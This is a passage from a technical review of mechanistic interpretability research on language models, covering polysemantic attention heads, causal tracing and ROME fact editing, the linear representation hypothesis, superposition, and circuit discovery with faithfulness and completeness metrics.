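They took the ten latents with the largest share for each head and judged by hand whether these were related. In 14 heads, all ten were closely related. The other 130 heads, about 90%, appeared to do at least two different tasks.

The count may be too high or too low. A head may seem to have only one function if a rarer second one does not appear among its top ten latents. People can also fail to see what the examples of one broad function have in common, and so mistake it for several.

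Kissane and colleagues confirmed the result without an autoencoder for one head, 10.2 (layer 10, head 2). Its latents suggested that the head copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. The researchers built a set of prompts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 increased the model's prediction error the most on both sets. This test is much stronger evidence than inspecting the latents, but it concerns one head out of 130.

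Luger and colleagues give a clear example of a head with several behaviours in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had described the head as measuring the width of a line of text, which it does by attending from one line break to a previous one. On ordinary text, it also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form three separate clusters, one for each behaviour. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit missing from the descriptions based on examples.

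A second head can seem to have one function or several, depending on how its behavior is described. Earlier work had found that it selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text it was also active in dialogues and in sentiment classification. These could look like three unrelated functions, but in each case the head copied something that the model had already marked as relevant to what comes next, and its activations formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single, general function. They are unsure partly because they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

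Polysemanticity causes less trouble in a head than in a neuron. A neuron that responds to both chess and cooking writes in the same direction in either case, so later components need other neurons' outputs to distinguish the topics. A head can write information about years in one direction and about line breaks in another, so later components can distinguish them from that head's output alone. As Luger and colleagues point out, a head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition.

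### Functions shared between heads

Heads that share a label may still do different jobs. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 in GPT-2 small specialises in longer repetitions, though it seems redundant with head 5.5, the other induction head in layer 5. They used random sequences to measure how much each head attends to the token that induction would pick out. When only one preceding token matched, the average attention weight was about 0.7 for head 5.5 but below 0.3 for head 5.1. With longer matches, head 5.1's average also rose above 0.7. They then took longer repetitions from real text and replaced a token so that only one preceding token still matched. Head 5.1's average fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

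A single function may also be spread over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for it by training replacements for whole attention layers. In the small model Pythia-160M, they replaced the 12 heads of each layer with about 6,000 units, each of which writes in a single direction, and only 64 of which are active at any token. About a quarter of the learned units drew on more than one original head. One unit, for instance, performs induction only for the word "you" and is split almost equally between two heads in layer 5.

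They also found units that work together. On the prompt "36+62=" in Llama 3.1 8B, three units carry the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions.

Luger and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2026 that they knew of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real language model. Under their stricter standard, a behaviour must be hard to interpret in any single head and become clear only when several heads are viewed together. The "you" unit does not meet this standard, because each of the two heads behind it is recognisably an induction head by itself. Luger and colleagues also note that units with one output direction split up functions that need many. Induction can copy any token, but He and colleagues' method yields separate induction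 units for last names, abbreviations and the token "ve". He and colleagues' figure of a quarter therefore depends partly on how their method divides functions.

Toy models avoid this difficulty because researchers know in advance what the model has to compute. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports experiments on transformers that must track several independent factors in a sequence. Some heads specialised in one factor, some combined to track one, and some served several at once, depending on the data, the number of heads and the course of training. This variation is possible because the task constrains only the sum of the heads' contributions. If the sum has to be 6, one head can contribute 6 or two heads can contribute 3 each. So a head that looks uninterpretable may belong to a group that performs a precise computation.

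### Two meanings of "layer"

In one sense, "layer 15" means a sublayer, the attention block or the MLP, and the update that it writes. In the other sense, it means $x^{(15)}$, the whole residual stream at that depth. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, this second object is a running total:

$$x_i^{(15)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{15} \left( \text{attn}_i^{(l)} + \text{mlp}_i^{(l)} \right).$$

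Here $\text{attn}_i^{(l)}$ is the sum of the heads' outputs in layer $l$, and $\text{mlp}_i^{(l)}$ is the output of that layer's MLP. The total contains the token's initial vector and thirty updates, only two of which come from layer 15.

Suppose a researcher runs a model on a prompt about the Space Needle and replaces the residual stream after layer 15, at every position, with the values from an equally long prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The model will give exactly the answer it gives for the Eiffel Tower, because the later layers receive nothing else. The same replacement after layer 14 or 16 would have the same effect, so the result reveals nothing about layer 15. Replacing the residual stream at a single position shows where the relevant information is at that depth, but not which of the thirty earlier updates put it there.

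### Tracing and editing facts

The best-known attempt to assign a function to particular layers concerns factual knowledge. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied causal tracing to the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL. They first ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". In a second run, they added random noise to the vectors representing the subject, "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal activation to its value from the first run, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

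Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. That is a claim about a layer in the second sense. To find which sublayers were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately at the same token. MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6.

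Meng and colleagues ran another experiment to help separate carrying information from processing it. They restored the residual stream at a given layer but held the later MLPs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. The lowest layers carried the subject's name, but the model needed the middle MLPs to get from the name to the answer. They concluded that middle MLPs recall facts about a subject at its last token and that attention in later layers copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

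They tested this by changing a fact with a method called rank-one model editing, or ROME. It treats the MLP's second matrix $W$ as a memory that maps a vector $k$, which stands for the subject, to a vector $v$, which carries what the model recalls about it. To store a new value $v_*$ for the subject $k_*$, ROME sets

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*},$$

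with vectors written as columns. Multiplying by $k_*$ confirms that $\hat W k_* = v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the vectors that occur in ordinary text and keeps the change small for other subjects.

On a test with 10,000 statements, ROME raised the rate of desired answers from 22.2% to 99.8%. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so the success rate alone does not confirm the account of how the model stores facts. Meng and colleagues put more weight on the finding that ROME's edits also worked on paraphrases and did not change answers about other subjects.

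In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. Tracing located many of these facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for editing, and close to zero at most other layers. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

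ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance presumably lies between the last layer and the others. When nearly every edit succeeds, tracing has little left to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, so ROME's high success rate can't be the whole reason tracing predicts so little.

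One suggestion is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, since each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose the MLP in layer 18 adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle" relative to "Paris". An edit in layer 6 that adds 8 in favour of "Paris" will change the answer even if layer 18 works as before. The edit then succeeds although the original fact is still in place.

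This fits one part of Meng and colleagues' account, their conjecture that any middle MLP could store any fact, but not the practice of using tracing to choose the layer to edit. The two papers also rely on conflicting evidence about whether layers are interchangeable. Meng and colleagues cite a finding that reordering layers makes little difference, while Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

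Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information during a run, while editing shows where a change can control the output. Tracing results may therefore be correct but still be a poor guide to editing. Similarly, a successful edit is weak evidence that researchers have found where the model stores a fact, unless they also show that similar edits fail elsewhere.

### What changes with depth

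Zeiler and Fergus (2014), cited by Barez and colleagues, found that early layers of the image network AlexNet detect edges and deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. GPT-2 small shows a similar progression, but it partly reverses at the end. Kissane and colleagues found mostly single words, word pairs and other syntactic properties in the attention outputs of layers 0 to 3, and more abstract properties in layers 4 to 9. The last layer, 11, again dealt mostly with grammar and word pairs. Some return to surface properties is to be expected, since the model has to end with a specific token.

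Deeper layers also seem harder to interpret. He et al. used a language model to score how well short descriptions fit their attention units in Pythia-160M. Scores fell with depth, both for these units and for sparse autoencoder latents. They suggest that later units may be more polysemantic, or that the scoring method may miss patterns that span long distances. Their data don't distinguish between these explanations, so the lower scores may partly reflect the limits of the scoring method.

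Luger and colleagues found induction heads at all depths of Claude Haiku 3.5. Those in early layers often match identical tokens, while those in the middle layers match more loosely, for example a word with its translation or "aunt" with "uncle". One middle-layer head matches rhymes. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream" earlier in the poem. It differs from a literal induction head only in its QK part, which matches the vowel sound instead of the word. Its OV part copies the line break, as a literal induction head's would.

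## Features

Researchers have to find features, whereas neurons, heads and layers are given by the architecture. They also define "feature" differently. Joshi and colleagues list four current uses: a neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit. They contrast these with causal representation learning, a neighbouring field that assumes real underlying factors generated the data and tries to recover them. Their own definition, the most permissive, counts any subspace of a representation as a feature, though only further evidence can show whether it means anything.

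In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had the same difficulty in defining features as properties of the input. They tentatively define them as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. If every function of the input counted, "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". Limiting features to properties that people understand would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein model discovers before chemists do.

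### One count, four senses

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude Haiku 3.5 decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. To do this, the model must track how many characters it has seen since the last line break. In one prompt, the count is 42 at the last word, "called".

The count is a property of the input, and anyone can compute it without looking at the model.

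A linear probe, which predicts the count as a weighted sum of the residual stream's coordinates, reaches an $R^2$ of 0.985 after layer 1. This suggests that the count has a direction, but it does not show that the counts lie along a line. You can identify each step of a spiral staircase by its height, although the steps do not form a straight line.

Gurnee and colleagues found that a learned dictionary spreads the character count across ten latents, each responding over its own range. At the word "called", two of them are active, one for roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other for roughly 45 to 65.

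Finally, the count is a causal variable held in a subspace. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among these averages. Deleting this subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for 42 with the average for another count, within the six dimensions, changed whether the model broke the line. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give a general formula for such a swap. If $P$ projects onto the subspace, it amounts to

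$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - P)\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,h_{\text{source}},$$

so everything outside the subspace stays as it was and the part inside comes from another run.

A paper that counts features could therefore report one or ten here. Under the definition used so far, the character count and its six-dimensional subspace together make up a single feature.

### The linear representation hypothesis

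Most work on features assumes some version of the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Elhage and colleagues gave it, an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions,

$$h = \sum_i x_i w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. The strengths $x_i$ may depend on the text in complicated ways. Only the step from strengths to activations has to be linear. The formula makes three commitments, and each can fail while the others hold.

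| Commitment | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A concept is a direction. | The concept needs several directions at once, or its direction changes with the context. |
| Strength is length. | Making the vector longer turns one value into another instead of making the same concept stronger. |
| Concepts add. | The change that a concept makes to the vector depends on which other concepts are present. |

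The classic evidence that features combine by addition comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Lee and colleagues report that GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. The clearest counterexample to the claim that a vector's length represents a feature's strength comes from recurrent networks, which can store token positions in concentric layers, so that length helps to identify the position.

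It is harder to show that a model doesn't represent a concept as a direction, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were only 62% to 75% accurate. Probes trained to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece" reached 99%, because the model represented the board relative to the player.

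This flexibility makes the hypothesis hard to evaluate. A single counterexample would refute the strong version, that networks represent all features linearly, but the weak version, that they represent some features linearly, is compatible with any number of counterexamples. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify a model, a place in it, a feature and a dataset, and to state whether the model uses the feature or whether it is merely readable there. This seems right, and it turns the hypothesis into many small claims, most of which nobody has tested.

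### The arithmetic of superposition

If feature directions had to be at right angles, the residual stream of GPT-2 small could hold only 768 features. Superposition allows more, at a price that a small example makes visible. Take three features in a plane, with unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_i \cdot w_j = \cos 120^\circ = -0.5.$$

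To read feature $i$, a later component takes the inner product of $w_i$ with the activation and applies a ReLU. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, split this reading into a signal and an interference term. Without a bias, it is

$$\hat x_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j\Big).$$

| True strengths | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
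|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, its interference with the other two is negative, so the ReLU removes it and all three features are read correctly. When two are active at full strength, each lowers the other's reading to 0.5. The ReLU doesn't correct this error because it leaves positive values unchanged. A component that reads only feature 1 therefore receives 0.5 both when feature 1 is active alone at half strength and when features 1 and 2 are both active at full strength. When all three are active at full strength, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as when none are active.

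Whether the overlap is worth it depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely features are active. Suppose each feature is on, at strength 1, with probability $p$, independently of the others. The total squared error is 0.5 when two are on and 3 when all three are, so on average it is

$$3p^2(1-p)\cdot 0.5 + p^3 \cdot 3 = 1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3.$$

The alternative is to give two features an axis each and always guess $p$ for the third, which gives an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.1$, the error is about 0.017 with superposition and 0.09 with the third feature dropped. At $p = 0.5$, the errors are 0.56 and 0.25, so dropping the feature is better. The two errors are equal at $p = 1/3$.

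Elhage and colleagues found that small ReLU networks represent more features, but with interference between them, when the features are sparse. The networks had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, the networks represented only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity, they represented four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, in a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon overlap by +0.31, so a ReLU needs a negative bias to remove the interference. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same toy model and describes an intermediate regime in which directions overlap but the network still leaves out some features.

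How much room this creates depends on how later components read the features. In the example, a decoder designed for at most two active features could recover both strengths exactly, but it would have to do more than take an inner product. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) covers the general case of $m$ features with at most $k$ active. If any decoding procedure is allowed, about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough, up to a constant. If decoding must be linear, about $k^2 \log m$ are enough, and nearly that many are necessary. Either way, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But doubling the number of features active at once roughly doubles the dimensions needed with unrestricted decoding and quadruples them with linear decoding. Adding a bias and an activation function to a linear probe does not change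 its requirement much.

All this makes superposition plausible in language models but does not measure how much of it they have. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what generalises from their toy models.

Real features are also correlated, so interference between them can carry information and not just add noise for a ReLU to filter out. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders to compress lists of which words appear in passages of Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, and the autoencoder gave them overlapping directions, so the presence of one helped to reconstruct the other.

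### Circles, curves and pairs

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, distinguish multidimensional features that can be split into simpler ones from those that can't. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or that never occur together, like separate directions for dog breeds. By clustering sparse autoencoder latents, they found weekdays and months arranged in circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. These circles scored high on their measures of irreducibility.

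A circle suits arithmetic that wraps around. If day $\alpha$ sits at

$$\left(\cos \tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin \tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right),$$

adding two days is a turn of about 103 degrees, and it takes Sunday to Tuesday as easily as Monday to Wednesday. On a line numbered from 1 to 7, Sunday plus two is 9, which is no day at all.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation at the weekday's token to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole residual stream at that token. When they moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the point's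 angle. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so having a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

The intervention also matters because a circular shape alone is weak evidence for a two-dimensional feature. In Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder, the months form a circle even though each month is a separate yes-or-no input. The circle arises because neighbouring months appear in similar passages.

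Engels and colleagues regard their circular features as linear in one sense, since each lies in a flat subspace and adds to the rest of the activation. But these features contradict the idea that each concept has a single direction, with the length along it giving the concept's strength. The researchers found few such features that they could interpret, and they do not know whether more exist.

The character count strains the hypothesis in a similar way. On a straight ray with equal steps, position 150 would need a vector 150 times as long as position 1, or else neighbouring positions would be too close to tell apart. A curve in six dimensions keeps the lengths similar and the positions distinct. It also makes comparison possible. Suppose, to simplify, that the current count $i$ and the line width $k$ are points on a circle at angles $\theta i$ and $\theta k$. An attention head that rotates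 one of them by $\theta\epsilon$ before taking the inner product computes

$$\cos\big(\theta(i + \epsilon - k)\big),$$

which is largest when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain. With one-dimensional codes, the inner product would be proportional to $i \times k$, which has no peak near the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that do this with different offsets. The ten latents approximate the same curve, so a description in latents is not wrong here, only more fragmented.

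Sentence structure is a problem for adding. If the vector for a sentence were the sum of the vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* proposes that models multiply before they add. Each word, called a filler, has a vector $f$, each position, called a role, has a vector $r$, and the sentence is

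$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

where $f \otimes r$ is the table of all products of an entry of $f$ with an entry of $r$. Let cats be $(1,0)$ and dogs $(0,1)$, and let subject be $(1,0)$ and object $(0,1)$. Leaving out the verb, $W$ and $b$, the two sentences become

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

while the plain sum of the fillers is $(1,1)$ for both.

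Replacing the original representations in seven language models with ones built from this formula changed the models' behaviour little. When the researchers edited such a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from subject to object, the model behaved as if its input had described a clever lawyer.

The paper argues against saving the simple hypothesis by treating "cats as subject" as a concept with its own direction, because this would require a separate direction for every pairing of word and position. The formula is compatible with such directions, since for a fixed role its result is linear in the filler. But the paper also reports that the formula, fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, still worked for sentences in which it was, which would not be expected if the directions for each pairing were unrelated.

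The account is also incomplete. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted it to sentences of one fixed pattern and obtained an $R^2$ above 0.90 for models that produce text embeddings, but only above 0.60 for ordinary language models. They also chose the roles by hand.

### Are features the network's own units?

Many researchers hope that features are the parts from which the network itself builds its representations. The most explicit recent argument is by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Together with an older point about architecture, it runs as follows:

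1. Components pass information on through matrices, so a later component can pick out a property in one step only if the property has a suitable direction.
2. Every activation is a sum of a few directions from a large stock, and no two such sums give the same vector.
3. The inputs exercise the features in all combinations, up to the number that can be active at once.
4. Therefore only one efficient dictionary describes the activations exactly.

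The step to the conclusion is a theorem that any exact dictionary with fewer entries must use at least twice as many of them on some input. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins one word for the pair. The word saves effort until they see a tree without a pavement and need two words to describe it, one of them meaning "no pavement".

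Each premise is open to doubt. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) defends a strong form of the architectural point, that directions which stay the same across contexts are necessary wherever components communicate linearly. Elhage and colleagues are more cautious, because a network can also extract information from a non-linear code over several layers. The circles and curves cast doubt on the second premise, because a few fixed directions can only approximate a continuous curve. The third is false whenever one feature implies another, as "tabby" implies "cat". Peng and colleagues have another theorem for such hierarchies, but it concerns what dictionaries approximately recover. They also acknowledge that such a strong conclusion might be evidence against the premises.

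If the units are real, the same ones should recur in dictionaries of different sizes or trained on different texts. In a test on two embedding models, about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries. The overlap between dictionaries trained on different kinds of text was 26% to 59%. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, mostly gave 0% and never more than 15%.

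The opposing view is that features depend on the analyst's choices, including the choice of coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a direction added to an activation and a direction used to read from one are different kinds of object, even if both are lists of numbers. If both are $(1,1)$, their inner product is 2. Doubling the first coordinate of every activation turns the added vector into $(2,1)$, and the reading vector must become $(0.5, 1)$ to keep the product at 2. The two vectors, which were identical, now point in different directions. In an attention head, stretching the queries this way and shrinking the keys to compensate leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so angles between features in those spaces are not facts about the model.

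This weakens Peng and colleagues' theorem less than one might expect, because if a decomposition is exact, a change of coordinates changes the directions but not which features are active on which inputs. But real dictionaries are approximate. Training minimises squared error, and stretching an axis changes which errors are large and therefore which latents the dictionary learns.

The dependence on data is harder to answer. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, sentiment and topic always change together in the texts a researcher uses, so no analysis of those texts can separate them, whatever the model does. The labels also depend on people, as they do for neurons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that whether a latent counts as polysemantic depends on the human vocabulary.

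The analyst's choices alone cannot explain how much the dictionaries overlap, particularly for features common in every kind of text. But much of each dictionary remains unmatched when the training texts differ. Finding the same latent in several dictionaries is also not enough to show that the model uses it.

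## Circuits

Researchers define a circuit within a graph $G = (V, E)$ of the whole model. The nodes $V$ are the chosen units, and the edges $E$ run from each unit to every unit that can receive its output. The circuit is a subgraph $(V_C, E_C)$ that they believe carries out the behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) also requires the circuit to contain at least one path from an input node to an output node.

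Transformers have many more edges than components, because every component adds to the residual stream and every later component reads from it. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small can receive information from 144 sources (the initial token vectors, 132 earlier heads and 11 earlier MLPs) at each of its query, key and value inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in the whole model, which has only 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

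### Circuits and lists of important parts

A circuit specifies which units are important and how information passes between them. Suppose that removing any one of three heads, A, B and C, stops a model from giving the right answer. The heads could form a chain, in which A passes something to B and B passes something to C. Or A and B could each send C something different, and C could need both. Removing heads one at a time gives the same result in either case. A researcher can tell the two arrangements apart by blocking only what A sends to B, which stops the model from giving the right answer only if the heads form a chain.

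Many studies of circuits test something closer to a list of components than a connected circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, score every node, keep the highest-scoring ones, and include whatever edges connect them. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, states that experiments on groups of neurons do not recover the connections between them. Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step ("Simba" in this example). This made Gemma 3 1B prefer the intermediate answer in 8 of 10 cases.

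Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 7 of those 8 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference on their own. In Qwen3 1.7B this happened in only 3 of 10 cases. These experiments establish that the neurons affect the answer and that the full group is rarely necessary, but they don't establish which neurons feed into which others.

Whether a circuit is treated as a set of nodes or a set of edges also affects how accurate it appears. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran their circuits with only the selected edges, and again with every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one selected edge. Keeping the extra edges raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit can look accurate because of edges that do not belong to it.

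### The choice of node

Li and Subramani repeated one analysis with different nodes, using six tasks and five models. For each prompt they kept the top 10% of nodes, and they defined a task's circuit as the nodes selected for at least half of 1,000 prompts. They measured reuse, the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. They also measured whether a circuit is specific to its task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit, the specificity gap for task A is

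$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B.$$

| Nodes | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

When the nodes are attention heads and whole MLPs, a task seems to have a stable circuit, but removing another task's circuit harms performance on the task almost as much as removing its own. When the nodes are neurons, a circuit matters mainly for its own task but includes very little of what the model uses on any one prompt. Results for sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B were similar to those for neurons on both measures.

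The overlap between circuits arises partly because each MLP is treated as a single component. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. Each MLP contains thousands of neurons, so it is unsurprising that very different tasks need the same MLPs.

A choice of node can also exclude components that a task depends on. Removing the neuron circuit for the Mary and John task left accuracy on that task unchanged. The neuron circuits contained no attention heads, which perform much of the computation for this task, at least in GPT-2 small.

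Circuits also differ in whether they distinguish between token positions. Wang and colleagues treat the same head at different positions as separate nodes, so their circuit can specify that a head matters only at the second "John". Makou and colleagues keep or discard each edge for all positions at once, and acknowledge that their circuits therefore can't reveal specialisation by position.

### The circuit for the Mary and John task

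Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads and uses 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position. They found it by working backwards from the logits, using a form of activation patching that changes only selected paths. The prompt is again "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Group | Heads | Acts at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
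| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the token before "went" was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
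| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

These heads form a circuit through their connections. The induction heads' keys at "went" include the output of the previous-token heads (K-composition). The induction and duplicate-token heads write the position of the first "John" into the residual stream at the second "John". The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and carry this information to the final "to" through their values (V-composition). It then enters the name movers' queries (Q-composition), so they attend to "Mary" more than to "John" and copy what they attend to.

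In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". This role is unusual because, under the standard account, an induction head that finds "went" after an earlier "John" should predict "went" again. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce this pointer.

They did investigate what the S-inhibition heads pass on. These heads' output could contain the position of the first "John", the name itself, or both. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the output with values from prompts that changed one signal or the other, for example by swapping the first two names. The mean logit difference was 3.55 at the start. It fell to 2.45 with an unrelated name, to −0.99 with the opposite position, and to −3.16 with both signals reversed. A simple sum fits the results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

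$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t.$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the opposite one, while $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the prompt. Position has more than twice the effect of the name.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads unexpectedly, when they removed all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They selected the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the removal. Four of these resemble ordinary name movers. The others are more varied. For example, head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. Kissane and colleagues found that head 10.2 copies digits and completes web addresses in other texts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

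The 26 heads perform the task together with the model's MLPs, all of which Wang and colleagues left running. When they removed every MLP after the first in a separate test, the model could no longer do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score a circuit $C$, Wang and colleagues run the model with every head outside it knocked out. They replace each of these heads' outputs with its average over prompts that have the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about who is who and keeps information about the grammar. Let $F(C)$ be the mean logit difference that results, and $F(M)$ that of the full model $M$. Faithfulness is then

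$$|F(M) - F(C)|,$$

where a lower score is better. The circuit scores 0.46, which is 13% of the model's 3.56.

A good score here does not guarantee that the circuit includes everything the model uses. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either one alone produces a logit difference of 3. If the model also scores 3, $C_1$ has a perfect faithfulness score although it omits half of the machinery. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar after the same removals, so that for every subset $K$ of $C$,

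$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small. Removing $K = C_1$ leaves the first circuit empty, with a logit difference of 0, while the model still scores 3 through $C_2$. The difference of 3 reveals the omission.

Minimality requires every node $v$ in the circuit to contribute. For each one there must be a set $K$ of other nodes such that

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

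is large. The set $K$ is there because of redundancy. In a circuit that contains both copies, removing one node of $C_1$ changes nothing while $C_2$ still works. Once $C_2$ is gone, removing a node that $C_1$ needs lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0.

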